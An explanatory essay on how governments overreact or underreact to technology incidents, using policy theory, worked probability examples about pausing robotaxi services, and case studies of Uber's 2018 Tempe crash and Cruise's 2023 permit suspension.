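# Overreaction and underreaction to technology incidents, and what they imply for AI policy

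## What counts as overreacting or underreacting to an incident?

Political scientists use the terms policy overreaction and policy underreaction for government responses that are poorly matched to a problem. An overreaction does more harm than good, and an underreaction comes too late or does too little. Governments have been accused of both after failures of new technology. In 2026, China froze new permits for robotaxis (driverless taxis) for several months after an outage in Wuhan, as San Vicente (2026) reported in *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis après les incidents*. US regulators counted hundreds of crashes involving Tesla's driver-assistance software, which steers and brakes under human supervision, but did not order the feature off the road.

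Neither a freeze nor a long list of crashes shows by itself that anyone reacted wrongly. The freeze may do little harm and guard against a large danger, and the crashes may be few for the number of miles driven. Judging the reaction requires a standard and terms with fixed meanings.

### Incidents, near misses and exposure

An incident is an event outside normal operation in which a technology causes harm or does something it was not meant to do. According to the AI Incident Database's *Entity* page on the Chinese technology company Baidu, at least 100 of its driverless taxis reportedly stopped in live traffic in Wuhan on 31 March 2026, some of them on elevated roads, and police reported no injuries. The outage was an incident even though it caused no reported harm. A near miss is an event that could foreseeably have become a harmful incident but did not. A car that stops on an elevated road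 without being hit is a near miss as well as a malfunction, so an incident with no casualties can still be evidence of danger.

Exposure is the amount of use, measured in units such as miles, searches or users. Dividing the number of incidents by exposure gives a rate. Forty crashes work out to four per million miles if they happened over 10 million miles, but only 0.4 per million if they happened over 100 million. A comparison with human drivers requires the rate.

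A freeze is a temporary stop on a technology's use or expansion, such as a permit suspension or a moratorium. A ban is a legal prohibition with no set end date.

### Maor's two concepts

Much of the current vocabulary comes from the political scientist Moshe Maor. In *Policy overreaction*, Maor (2012) pointed out that research on policy success and failure did not account for policies that do "too much" or act "too soon". He later defined overreaction, in *Strategic Policy Overreaction as a Risky Policy Investment*, as a policy that imposes objective or perceived social costs without offsetting objective or perceived benefits. Maor, Tosun and Jordan (2017), in *Proportionate and disproportionate policy responses to climate change*, give a different test for underreaction, which is whether the policy yields less net utility (benefits minus costs) than another policy would have. They describe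 the typical case as a slow, insufficient or absent response to increased risk or opportunity.

The overreaction test compares a policy's benefits with its own costs, while the underreaction test compares the policy with an alternative that nobody enacted. Taken literally, the underreaction test catches far too much, since a ruinously harsh ban also yields less than some milder policy would have. The test therefore has to rely on the words "slow" and "insufficient" to exclude such cases. Maor's overreaction test also misses some policies that are harsher than necessary, such as a nationwide freeze that brings a small net gain where a narrow repair order would have brought a large one.

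Doing nothing also takes several forms. *Inaction, under-reaction action and incapacity*, a study of Italian vaccination policy, borrows a classification from the political scientists McConnell and 't Hart. Officials may not act because they think the state should not intervene, because institutions are deadlocked, because they lack the tools, or because they are too stretched to notice the problem. All four can leave the public equally exposed, but they call for different remedies, and an official who lacked legal powers has a better excuse than one who never looked for the problem.

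The word "perceived" in Maor's definition makes the verdict depend partly on whom one asks. Maor and colleagues add that a response that looks disproportionate at one time may look proportionate later, and *Disproportionate policy response* concedes that the comparison case, the proportionate response, is problematic. A stricter definition avoids some of these problems. An overreaction is a response whose costs exceed its benefits, and an underreaction is a response too slow or too weak for the risk, or no response at all. Both verdicts rest on what officials knew, or could readily have found out, when they decided, not on hindsight. People will still disagree about the estimates.

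### Size, speed, target and duration

A response to an incident can be wrong in size, by restricting too much or too little, or in speed, by coming before the basic facts are known or years afterward. Maor's terms "too much" and "too soon" also separate size from speed.

A reaction can also have the wrong target. *Waymo pauses robotaxi rides on US freeways after California ban* (CNA, 2026) reports that a California regulator barred the robotaxi company Waymo from the state's freeways in November 2026. The ban applied to one company and one type of road. China's freeze reached well beyond Baidu, though *Robotaxis en Chine* (Tessier, 2026) also links it to the Baidu outage.

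Finally, a response can end too early or continue after the reason for it has passed (duration). Officials corrected course in the American bank rescue of 2008. Congress committed $700 billion within a month of the collapse of the investment bank Lehman Brothers, then cut the sum to $475 billion once the banks had stabilised, as Maor recounts in an essay for the London School of Economics.

A response can be too harsh on one of these points and too weak on another, in which case there is no single answer to whether it was "too strong". Suppose a regulator orders every robotaxi in the country off the road the morning after a crash, then lifts the order two weeks later, before anyone has examined the software. The order is too broad and too short. A freeze on new permits has a similar flaw if the faulty software is already running in cars with old permits, because it holds up firms that had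 no failure and leaves the hazard on the road.

### A worked example

A hypothetical robotaxi service drives 10 million miles a month and has 1 injury crash per million miles, compared with 3 for human drivers on the same roads. After an odd incident, engineers suspect a hidden software fault that, if it exists, would make the service's true rate 5. If the regulator pauses the service, human drivers take over all of its miles.

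| Injury crashes per month | No fault | Hidden fault |
|---|---|---|
| Service keeps running | 10 | 50 |
| Human drivers replace it | 30 | 30 |
| Effect of a pause | 20 more | 20 fewer |

If *p* is the probability of a fault, a pause changes the expected number of crashes per month by 20(1 − *p*) − 20*p*, or 20 − 40*p*. The pause therefore reduces expected crashes only if a fault is more likely than not. Pausing adds 16 expected crashes a month if the chance of a fault is 10%, and prevents 12 if the chance is 80%.

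Now suppose the regulator estimates a 10% chance of a fault and lets the service run, but the fault turns out to be real. A pause would have prevented 20 crashes a month, and the press will probably call the decision negligent. It was still the right decision on the evidence available. A regulator who paused at 10% and caught a fault would have made a worse decision and been lucky. But regulators are still responsible for gathering evidence that is easy to get. If one phone call to the company would have moved the estimate from 10% to 80%, the regulator should have called.

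Exposure matters when the regulator estimates *p*. Suppose a new software release has driven 1 million miles, and past experience suggests a 10% chance that any release has a serious fault. A sound release would average 1 crash over that distance and a faulty one 5. If crashes occur independently, three crashes raise the probability of a fault to about 20%, and a fourth raises it to about 56%. One more crash can therefore justify changing the decision from "keep driving" to "stop", and an outsider who sees only the fourth crash and the order that follows may mistake a sensible response for panic. If the same four crashes had occurred over 4 million miles, a serious fault would be very unlikely.

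The one-half threshold depends heavily on two of the example's assumptions. One is that human drivers replace every mile. If half the passengers stay at home instead, a pause leads to 15 crashes rather than 30. It then adds only 5 crashes if there is no fault and prevents 35 if there is one, so the break-even probability of a fault drops to 12.5% (leaving out the value of the lost trips).

The example also ignores what the regulator might learn. Suppose a one-month pause would reveal a fault that would otherwise stay hidden for a year. If the software is sound, the pause leads to 20 additional crashes. If it is faulty, the pause prevents at least 20 crashes a month for twelve months, or 240. The break-even probability of a fault is then 20 in 260, or about 8%. A short pause can therefore make sense even when a fault is too unlikely to justify a ban. This advantage disappears if engineers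 could run the same tests with the cars on the road. Once the tests have cleared the software, each further month of the pause adds 20 crashes with no benefit.

### The hidden cost of a shutdown

The table makes the harm caused by caution easy to see. In practice, that harm often falls on people whom nobody connects with the decision, and few researchers look for it. One attempt to find it concerns Japan after the 2011 accident at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. Nuclear power stations across the country stopped operating, fossil fuels replaced them, and electricity became more expensive.

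Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2019), in *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, treated the rise in electricity prices as a natural experiment. Because the rise came from the nuclear shutdown and not from changes in household demand, its effects are easier to separate from other influences on energy use and mortality. They found that higher prices led people to use less energy, which caused more deaths during very cold weather, when heating protects health. They estimated that, through higher electricity prices, the decision to stop nuclear production contributed to more deaths than the accident itself.

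That last comparison is weaker than it sounds, because the shutdown could not have prevented the deaths from the accident. It could only prevent a second accident, so the winter deaths should be compared with the probability of another meltdown multiplied by its likely death toll. In 2011 nobody could confidently say that this probability was close to zero. The comparison also depends on whether one counts deaths during the evacuation as part of the accident or as part of the response to it. The summary of the journal version (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2021) includes the causal chain but not the comparison, and presents the result as a previously undocumented health benefit of nuclear power.

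Other objections concern how the shutdown led to deaths. Japanese authorities also urged households to save electricity after the disaster, and some people may have turned down the heating for that reason and not because of the bill. The deaths also resulted from higher electricity prices, which the government could have softened with winter subsidies while keeping the reactors off. On that view, part of the harm came from how Japan paid for the shutdown.

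The core finding, that stopping a technology can kill people through its replacement, as in the robotaxi table, still seems meaningful. It makes shutting reactors down for the first months, when officials were still learning what had gone wrong, look more justified than leaving them idle through several winters. It does not establish that the shutdown was an overreaction.

Reviews of past policy can overlook such harms. In *Incomplete assessments*, Bavli, Sutton and colleagues (2026) examined 25 articles from the medical journal *The BMJ* that reviewed the Covid-19 response in Britain, Canada and the United States. Passages on the harms of the measures made up less than 1% of the text, and no article weighed harms against benefits. The articles generally argued that governments should have done more. Word counts are crude evidence, and a series on preparedness need not cover everything, but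 a review that looks only for underreaction will miss any overreaction.

### The political objection

Daugbjerg and McConnell, in *Rethinking disproportionate policy making by introducing proportionate politics*, object that this way of thinking leaves out too much politics. Politicians respond to perceived political threats as well as perceived threats to a programme. Much of what scholars call disproportionate policy is therefore also what Daugbjerg and McConnell call "proportionate politics", meaning that it is in proportion to the political problem even though it is out of proportion to the technical one.

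This is a persuasive explanation of behaviour, and Maor has moved some way towards it. *Deliberate disproportionate policy response* (Maor, 2019) argues that leaders who are vulnerable to voters overreact on purpose to please them. They also underreact on purpose to avoid blame, which may lead to a deliberate overreaction later. However, explaining a decision is different from judging it. Re-election benefits the minister, and there is no reason to count that benefit in a cost-benefit standard for public policy.

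Public trust is harder to dismiss. Maor and colleagues note that in a panic, leaders may overreact deliberately to restore confidence in government within days. If that confidence keeps people using a safe technology or following safety rules, it is a public benefit and should be counted as one. In the robotaxi example, the one-month pause added 16 expected crashes at a 10% chance of a fault. Suppose that refusing to pause risks a public backlash and a year-long ban on a sound service, which would add 240 crashes. The pause would then prevent more crashes than it adds if it lowers the risk of that ban by more than about 7 percentage points. An official who appeals to trust should offer some evidence that it does. Harsh measures can also destroy trust, and Bavli and colleagues argue that disregard for the harms of pandemic policy did so.

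The same accounting applies to one of Maor's favourite examples, the 2012 promise by Mario Draghi, head of the European Central Bank, to do "whatever it takes" to preserve the euro. Maor treats the promise as successful overreaction rhetoric, but if it calmed the markets at a cost below the damage it averted, it was not an overreaction by a cost-benefit standard, however extreme it sounded. That standard can meet the political objection only if it counts effects on confidence and behaviour as well as crashes and money. Governments can invoke those effects after the fact more easily than any others because they are the hardest to measure.

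## Why does one incident change policy when many others do not?

Most incidents don't change the law. An incident does so only when people notice it, someone has a remedy to offer, and officials want to adopt that remedy. Political scientists, psychologists and legal scholars have studied different parts of this process, so their explanations often fit together. They disagree most about whether officials who overreact or underreact do so by mistake or deliberately.

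### Focusing events

A focusing event is a sudden, visible, harmful event that puts a problem on the policy agenda. *After Disaster* (1997), by the political scientist Thomas Birkland, compares earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents as focusing events. Birkland writes in a summary on the Scholars Strategy Network's *Thomas A. Birkland* page that heavier damage and more news coverage go together with more attention to the underlying problem, but that the politics afterwards differ greatly between fields.

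Reda, in *Birkland Book Shows the Potential for Turning Disaster into Good Public Policy*, reports that the pressure to limit future damage is much stronger after an earthquake than after a hurricane that does equal damage. Scientists work on earthquakes before they happen, so experts with views on prevention are already in place when one strikes. Hurricanes were mostly a matter for meteorologists, and politicians dealt with the aftermath. Birkland found no "discernible advocacy coalition" for hurricanes, and Congress mainly provided relief money. He also found that events affecting more people did not put more pressure on elected officials.

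Damage therefore seems to attract attention, but it takes an organised group to turn attention into a demand for particular rules. The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989 hit a thinly populated stretch of Alaska and still led to new pollution controls. Nuclear power has organised groups on both sides, so they argue over what an accident means. Hurricanes Camille (1969) and Hugo (1989) are exceptions to the pattern, because they prompted some change without a standing coalition.

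An event can also draw attention away from other hazards, so that a strong response to one weakens the response to another. Birkland argues that the shift of focus to terrorism after the attacks of 11 September 2001 partly caused the decline in disaster management that Hurricane Katrina exposed in 2005.

### Three streams and a policy window

Birkland's finding about coalitions fits an older theory by the political scientist John Kingdon, who described policymaking as three largely independent streams: problems that people recognise, proposals that specialists have worked out, and political conditions such as elections and the public mood. A policy window is a short period in which a recognised problem, a ready proposal and political will coincide. A focusing event can supply the problem and often some of the will, but somebody must already have written the proposal.

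All three were present at Love Canal, a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls, New York, next to a disused canal in which a chemical company had buried more than 21,000 tons of waste. Kuran and Sunstein (1999), in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, trace how, from 1978, residents' fears about the site became national news. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) was drafting a law on abandoned waste dumps before the coverage began. In polls, 80% of Americans wanted prompt federal action. Congress passed the Superfund law in 1980, with $1.6 billion for clean-up over five years.

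A policy window can also open without a disaster. In *Recalibrating risk*, Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues (2017) give the example of the US Acid Rain Program of 1990, which followed no crisis. They suggest that US mass shootings may be the reverse case, where repeated crises brought no significant regulatory change. In Kingdon's terms, the problem was visible but the political will was missing.

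The theory is easier to apply afterwards than beforehand, because almost any new law can be described as three streams meeting. To predict anything, an analyst would have to check before the next incident whether a drafted proposal exists and who would vote for it. The theory also suggests how a response can fail to address the incident that prompted it. When a window is short, officials use the proposal that is ready, even though it may have been written for a different problem.

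### Long neglect and sudden correction

Much policy stays the same for years and then changes a great deal at once, and Kingdon's theory does not explain why. The political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones call this pattern punctuated equilibrium. Their theory, as Maor and Tosun summarise it in *The Politics of Non-Proportionate Policy Response*, is that governments alternate between underreacting and overreacting to information. Officials can attend to only a few problems at a time, so they overlook warning signs about the rest until something forces one of those problems to the top of the list. They then correct years of neglect in one move.

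Suppose a growing risk raises the right level of protection by one unit a year, and officials act only once the shortfall reaches ten units. They do nothing for nine years, then raise protection by ten units in the tenth. The increase looks drastic beside an ordinary annual adjustment, but it only brings protection to the right level. By a cost-benefit standard, the mistake was the nine years of delay, and the increase is an overreaction only if it goes far beyond that level.

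Neglect makes overreaction more likely. Officials who have ignored a problem for a decade have no good data on it and no tested remedies, and a public that feels deceived may see a moderate response as another excuse. Punctuated equilibrium explains why the response is sudden and large, but it doesn't by itself explain why the response might be larger than the risk warrants.

### Availability cascades

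The economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein offer one explanation. It starts from the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. One person who does this makes a private mistake, but a cascade begins when people's public reactions become examples for others.

In an informational cascade, people who know little adopt the belief that others appear to hold. Suppose each resident of a town has one private clue about whether a waste site is dangerous, and each clue is right two times in three. The first two residents say the site is dangerous. A third, whose own clue suggests it is safe, now has two clues against one and reasonably agrees with them. Everyone after that reasonably does the same, whatever their own clue suggests. A hundred worried residents may be relying on the evidence of two, and if the site is safe,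 the first two clues will both be wrong one time in nine.

In a reputational cascade, people say what they think others want to hear. They may privately doubt that the site is dangerous but keep quiet to avoid seeming callous. Their silence keeps reassuring evidence out of public discussion, which makes the danger more believable to people who have no information of their own. Kuran and Sunstein call the two processes working together an availability cascade, which usually follows a salient event. They call activists, companies or officials who try to set one off "availability entrepreneurs", and stress that such campaigns can do good by drawing attention to neglected problems.

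Lois Gibbs, a Love Canal resident, went door to door, organised protests and later appeared on national television. In 1978 the EPA found contamination at levels it considered unthreatening, but the local health department's figures meant little to frightened residents. In May 1980 *The New York Times* ran a front-page story on a leaked study, not yet peer reviewed, that reported chromosome damage in 11 of 36 residents. That month residents held two EPA officials hostage, and the next day President Carter ordered the relocation of 700 more families. Later reviews found no abnormal health trends among residents, and a 1982 EPA study of 6,000 samples found no environmental contamination.

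The officials of 1980 can't be faulted for missing much of that reassuring evidence, because it came later. The second relocation cost at least $3 million, which was modest for a precaution taken while a worrying study was under review. By 1994 Congress had allocated $13.6 billion to the national programme, Superfund, and Kuran and Sunstein argue that the money could have saved many more lives if spent on improving diets, encouraging exercise or reducing smoking. But Superfund's value depends on the risks at all the other sites it cleaned up, and the health of Love Canal residents is weak evidence about those risks.

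Their second case is Alar, a chemical that growers sprayed on apples. In 1989 an environmental group estimated that it would give cancer to one in 4,200 exposed preschool children, and the television programme *60 Minutes* reported the claim with a picture of an apple bearing a skull and crossbones. The EPA put the risk at one in 111,000 and later at one in 250,000. Shops and schools had removed apples before the first EPA figure appeared, and growers in Washington State lost at least $125 million in six months. The manufacturer withdrew Alar from the American market that year. Shoppers, growers and the company ended its use before any regulator had banned it, which shows that public alarm can have most of the effects of a ban.

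The government responded fastest in the third case. TWA Flight 800 crashed off New York in 1996, killing all 230 people on board, and rumours of terrorism spread at once. A White House commission proposed new security measures 45 days after its creation, and President Clinton approved most of them within a month. Kuran and Sunstein put the direct cost to taxpayers at $400 million a year and warn that slower, more expensive flights may lead travellers to drive instead, which is more dangerous. In 2000 investigators concluded that a fuel tank explosion, not terrorism, had caused the crash.

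These cases make a cascade a plausible account of how alarm grows, but Kuran and Sunstein picked them as illustrations, so they can't be used to estimate how often cascades happen or how often they mislead. Kuran and Sunstein acknowledge in footnotes that readers may disagree about any one case, and they cite a rival view that the Alar warnings rested on solid science. Alarm can also become widespread without people copying one another, as when millions see the same plane crash and each independently decides that flying is dangerous. To distinguish this from a cascade, a researcher would need to know whether people became afraid before or after they heard that others were.

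### Probability neglect

*Probability Neglect* (Sunstein, 2002) describes an error in which people know how likely a harm is but give that probability too little weight, whereas a cascade can make them overestimate the probability itself. An event brings a vivid worst case to mind, and strong emotion keeps people focused on that outcome instead of how likely it is. They then demand protection, and politicians who want to supply it have little reason to remind them of the odds.

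In experiments, people respond weakly to differences between small probabilities, whether or not emotion is involved. In one study Sunstein cites, people offered about the same for insurance against risks of one in 100,000, one in a million and one in 10 million. This is less surprising because each participant saw only one of the risks, and few people have a feel for one in a million on its own. But people also respond weakly when they can compare probabilities. In another study, participants would pay only 20% more to cut the risk of a serious injury by 12 in 100,000 than by 4 in 100,000, although under standard theory they should have paid about three times as much.

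A second factor is emotion, which can make people less sensitive to probability. Sunstein and Zeckhauser (2011), in *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks*, report that when they described the cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water vividly, people would pay the same to remove it even when the risk was ten times higher. People also wanted the same payment to accept a painful but harmless electric shock whether the chance of the shock was 1% or 100%.

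Ignoring probability would matter a great deal in the decision about pausing a robotaxi service, where the right answer changed as the chance of a hidden fault rose from 10% to 80%. A regulator who reacted like the people in the shock experiment would give the same order in both cases. However, most of these results come from surveys and imagined choices. Sunstein notes that people give more weight to probability when they can see what they give up by taking a precaution, and that car prices reflect differences in the risk of serious accidents. Regulators also have staff who can calculate the risks. The experiments are better evidence about what the public will ask for than about what a competent agency will do.

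The same habit can produce underreaction. People tend to sort situations into "safe" and "unsafe" and to treat risks below some threshold as zero. When researchers told people that the chance of dying in a car accident was 0.00000025 per trip, 90% said they would not wear a seat belt. It may be sensible for one person to ignore a risk of one in 500,000, but for a regulator responsible for 200 million people, the same risk means about 400 cases. An incident can quickly move a hazard from "safe" to "unsafe" even if its probability has hardly changed. Individuals would then show the same pattern of neglect and sudden alarm that Baumgartner and Jones describe in governments.

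### Mistake or strategy?

Maor argues that leaders can over- or underreact on purpose, not only because they are frightened or misinformed. He adds that deliberate overreactions tend to come in areas that leaders can manipulate to claim credit, and that leaders sometimes use them to signal an extreme position.

In two of Kuran and Sunstein's own cases, the public may have been mistaken, but at least some officials were not, and much of what they did was strategic. Hugh Carey, the governor of New York, was in a close race for re-election when he promised to move the first families from Love Canal. In 1980 he used President Carter's need for his support in the Democratic primaries to get $15 million in federal aid to buy new homes for the relocated residents. After the TWA crash, officials apparently did not believe the terrorism theory but acted as if they took it seriously.

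Private records are the most direct evidence of whether a response was strategic. If internal memos show that officials thought a risk was small while they described it in public as grave, the response was strategic. If officials were as alarmed in the memos as in their speeches, it was probably an error or a fair reading of frightening evidence. For underreaction, the equivalent evidence is a record showing that someone with the power to act received a warning and decided not to investigate.

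Researchers who lack such records can look at elections. If leaders are acting strategically, those who face a close vote should respond more strongly to the same kind of incident than those who are about to retire. If leaders are misreading the risk, the date of the election should make little difference. Researchers can also look at what officials do after good evidence emerges that the danger was small. A mistaken official who accepts the evidence relaxes the rule, whereas a strategic one waits until voters have stopped worrying. Carey's conduct is ambiguous on this test, because he toned down his statements in 1978 when scientists said that the dangers were overblown, but still pursued federal money two years later.

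News coverage is less useful than it looks for explaining why one incident changes policy and many others do not. *The Prevention Cycle* (Heerma van Voss, 2023) cites a study of foreign disaster relief by the economists Eisensee and Strömberg. When a major event such as the Olympics crowds the news, a disaster needs about six times as many casualties to attract the same amount of government relief. Since the Olympics do not affect how much help victims need, this is strong evidence that attention increases aid. But the pattern would be the same whether officials gave less because they did not notice the disaster or because they knew that voters had not noticed it.

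Reforms that give officials better risk estimates will help those who have honestly misjudged a risk, but will do little when officials already have the right estimate and are responding to voters.

### From cosmetic change to real reform

When officials decide to act, some of their options are largely for show. *Policy Shock* (2017), a volume on how industrialised democracies respond to major crises, covers ten cases in offshore oil, nuclear power and finance. The responses it describes range from cosmetic steps that hide inaction to stronger incentives, transparency requirements, reorganised agencies and tighter standards. Counting new laws would therefore be a poor way to measure how strongly governments react. A new agency with the same staff and powers as the old one may also get more press coverage than a technical standard that prevents another oil spill.

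The volume cannot show how often crises lead to reform, because Balleisen and colleagues chose cases in which some regulatory change typically followed. They wanted to know how regulation changes after a crisis, not whether it does. They also name Hurricane Katrina as a possible example of a crisis that brought no significant regulatory change. The storm led to a $90 billion federal spending package, but the money went mostly to relief, a pattern Birkland had described for hurricanes eight years earlier. Such spending can leave the rules about where and how people build largely unchanged.

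One of the volume's proposals is to create standing expert agencies that investigate the causes of crises and recommend policy. Having investigators in place beforehand shortens the delay, but an investigation still takes time, and the policy window may close before it ends. The opposite danger is proposing policy before the cause is known. In the TWA case, the White House commission made its proposals years before investigators settled the cause.

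### The prevention cycle

New rules and budgets can also fade. Heerma van Voss calls the usual pattern the prevention cycle, in which spending on prevention rises quickly after a disaster and then falls more slowly as people forget. "Spending" here includes any loss to society, such as lost electricity or civil liberties.

In his model, every hazard has a best level of prevention, at which the last dollar spent brings one dollar of benefit. Public opinion limits how close a government can get to that level. The public demands some measures because they are clearly worthwhile and rules out others because they look wasteful. Officials can choose freely only among the measures in between, which the public tolerates but does not demand.

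Suppose prevention is measured from 0 to 100 and the best level is 60. In normal times the public might demand at least 20 and tolerate no more than 40, so even an excellent government stops at 40. After a disaster the limits might move to 50 and 90, which lets the government choose 60. But if the minimum rises to 80, the same government has to do too much. A disaster can therefore correct an underreaction or cause an overreaction, depending on how far each limit moves. As attention fades, the limits drift back and prevention falls.

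American counterterrorism is the most dramatic of his examples. Spending rose from $16 billion in 2001, less than 1% of the federal budget, to $260 billion in 2008, or 8.7%, and then declined. Only about a quarter of the 2008 total was domestic. Most of the rest was spent abroad during the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq, so part of the later decline reflects troop withdrawals rather than fading concern about terrorism. Domestic spending looks more like a permanent increase than a cycle. It peaked at about five times its 2001 level. Its share of the federal budget fell from 2.2% in 2008 to 1.8% in 2017, but the budget grew by about a third over that period, so there was little or no decline in dollars.

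The Fukushima data have a similar problem, because the world total recovered while some of the strongest national reactions lasted. World nuclear generation fell by more than 10% between 2010 and 2012 and was back at its old level less than eight years later, mostly because of growth in East Asia. Heerma van Voss interprets this recovery as societies tiring of the cost of caution, which in Japan included an average rise of 37% in regional electricity prices over four years. But much of the East Asian growth came from new reactors in China. Japan still produced only about a quarter of its earlier nuclear output in 2019, and Germany went on to close all its reactors.

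Katrina fits the model better, though on a much shorter timescale. A federal programme that pays for protection against future disasters made record grants in the year of the storm, and its grants rose again in the severe years of 2016 and 2017. These increases are partly automatic, because presidential disaster declarations help release the money. It is still a strange way to plan, since a bad hurricane season is a poor guide to the next one. Public interest seems to have faded quickly. In 2006, 30% of New Orleans residents named flood prevention as one of their two main priorities for rebuilding, and in 2008 only 2% of the city's voters ranked prevention as their top concern. But the surveys asked different questions, and more people will rank something in their top two than first, so the true drop was probably smaller.

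Prevention spending can fall even when people haven't forgotten the risk. A city that builds a levee for $10 billion over two years and then maintains it for $100 million a year has cut its annual spending by 98%, yet it is better protected. Heerma van Voss accepts that combining prevention with rebuilding in this way can be efficient. He also cites the view that counterterrorism after 2001 was excessive. If that view is right, the later cuts were a correction.

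Quiet years can also be a good reason to relax protection. Suppose that after an attack, analysts think it equally likely that the yearly chance of another is 50% or 5%. Three years without an attack reduce the probability that the 50% figure is right to about 13%, and less protection may then be enough. The calculation fails if the protection prevented the attacks, because three quiet years would then be equally likely under either figure. Governments that prepared for the H1N1 influenza pandemic, for example, faced criticism for overreacting once the threat had passed. To tell whether officials forgot the risk or corrected their estimate of it, one would have to find out whether they cut protection after new evidence about the risk or simply after people stopped asking about it.

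## Why were robotaxis stopped within weeks of a failure?

Governments acted against self-driving services within a month of a failure in four prominent cases: Uber in Arizona in 2018, Cruise in San Francisco in 2023, Baidu in Wuhan in 2026 and Waymo in California later that year. No legislature had to pass a law first. In California and China, robotaxi companies need permits, which officials can suspend, narrow or stop issuing. The companies also control their fleets centrally and can take every car off the road in a day. Three of the four stopped more of their service than the government had required.

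### Uber in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo fitted with Uber's own driving system, and an employee sat behind the wheel to supervise it, so it was not yet a robotaxi.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents but does not regulate, investigated the crash for 20 months. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her variously as a vehicle, an unknown object and a cyclist, and never predicted that she would cross the car's path. Fortune (2019), reporting on the findings, said the software's designers had not designed it to account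 for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

The software detected an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact, too late to avoid it. Uber had designed the system not to brake hard if braking could only soften a crash, so it relied on the employee to intervene. She was streaming a television show on her phone and had spent about a third of the drive looking down.

Uber had also removed two safeguards. It disabled Volvo's emergency braking whenever the self-driving system was on, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere. In Volvo's simulations, that braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations. A few months before the crash, Uber had also cut the crew of each car from two people to one, which let it run more cars.

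Uber stopped all testing on public roads on 19 March. A week later Arizona's governor, Doug Ducey, told the state transport department to suspend Uber's testing indefinitely, according to Transport Topics' *Arizona Suspends Uber's Autonomous Vehicle Testing*. Ducey had no investigators' report, but he had seen the police video, which he called "disturbing and alarming" in a letter quoted by The Express Tribune. Uber did not return to public roads until 20 December, when it began driving a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. Each car now carried two employees, and Volvo's automatic braking stayed on.

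The governor's order had no immediate effect on the road because Uber had already parked its cars, but it meant Uber could no longer decide by itself when to return to Arizona. Although the order came before anyone had established the cause, it is hard to call it an overreaction because it disrupted so little.

Earlier that month, Ducey had updated Arizona's rules to allow cars with nobody behind the wheel (Fortune, 2018). A company running such cars had to send the state a written statement of compliance, which nobody verified. A company with an employee in the car, like Uber, did not have to send anything.

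The NTSB found that Arizona's insufficient oversight contributed to the crash. Twenty months after the crash, the state had founded a research institute but still did not review safety plans before allowing tests. It had suspended a company that had already stopped testing and left that company's competitors under the same loose rules. Arizona underreacted, because reviewing a safety plan takes little effort and the state knew by then what could happen without one.

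### What one death can show

Whether a single death is enough data to justify a suspension depends on how far the cars had driven. Uber's test fleet had covered roughly 3 million miles. That is consistent with the NTSB's count of about 50,000 trips on one 11.2-mile loop in Tempe, which comes to about 560,000 miles on that route alone.

In testimony to the Senate, the NTSB put US road deaths in 2018 at 36,560. Americans drive a little over 3 trillion miles a year, so human drivers are involved in a little under 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles. If Uber's cars had been exactly as safe, the expected number of deaths in 3 million miles would have been:

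3,000,000 × 1.2 / 100,000,000 = 0.036

If deaths occur independently at a constant rate, cars as safe as ordinary drivers would have had a 1 − e^(−0.036), or about 3.5%, chance of at least one death by then, so a death that early would have been quite surprising. The probability that the cars were that safe is a different quantity, which also depends on what else was known about them.

One death is also too little data to estimate the true rate precisely. The simplest estimate is one death per 3 million miles, or 33 per 100 million, about 28 times the human rate. But the 95% confidence interval, the range of rates reasonably compatible with a single death, runs from about 0.8 to 186 per 100 million miles, which is anywhere from slightly safer than human drivers to more than 150 times as deadly.

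An official has to combine this evidence with earlier beliefs. Suppose an official had thought there was a 20% chance that Uber's cars were ten times as deadly as human drivers and an 80% chance that they were equally safe. A first death at 3 million miles is about seven times likelier if the cars are ten times as deadly, so the 20% should rise to about 64%. An official who started at 5% should end at about 28%.

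There are reasons to be more cautious than this. Several companies were testing, and people examined Uber's mileage because one of its cars had killed someone. If the whole industry had driven 10 million miles by then, there was about an 11% chance that some company's car would have killed someone, even if every car was as safe as a human driver. The human average is also an awkward comparison because it includes drunk drivers and old cars, whereas Uber's cars were new, drove on mapped routes and had a supervisor.

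Still, a 28% chance of a tenfold danger is a good reason to stop a test programme. Pausing test cars, unlike pausing a taxi service, mostly eliminates their trips, so the main downside is a delay in developing a technology that may later save lives.

How the crash happened was also more informative than the number of crashes. A car whose software makes no allowance for people crossing outside a crosswalk will soon encounter another such person. Past crash totals would not have revealed this flaw. Uber's records showed 37 earlier crashes and incidents in self-driving mode, but another vehicle had hit the test car in 33 of them, and the test car had hit something in only two. A state could have learned far more before anyone died by asking Uber how its software handled jaywalkers and what happened if the supervisor looked away.

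### Cruise in San Francisco

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate permits for testing with a person in the car, testing without one, and deployment, which means operation for public use. The department can suspend or revoke a permit immediately if it finds an unreasonable risk to public safety. A suspension has no time limit, and the company has to satisfy the department before it gets the permit back.

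The DMV used this power against Cruise, the robotaxi company owned by General Motors (GM). On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which ran over her. The car detected a collision and tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. In a suspension order obtained by KQED, a San Francisco public broadcaster, the DMV wrote that Cruise had "failed to disclose" this manoeuvre.

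On 24 October the California DMV suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing. *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) cites four provisions of state regulations. Under two of them, the department found that the cars were unsafe for public operation and that Cruise's conduct posed an unreasonable risk. A third covers companies that misrepresent safety information, and the fourth requires the department to act immediately when people on a public road are in danger. Cruise could still test with a safety driver. The state's Public Utilities Commission then suspended its permit to carry passengers. Waymo, which had won permission to expand in the city at the same time as Cruise that August, kept operating.

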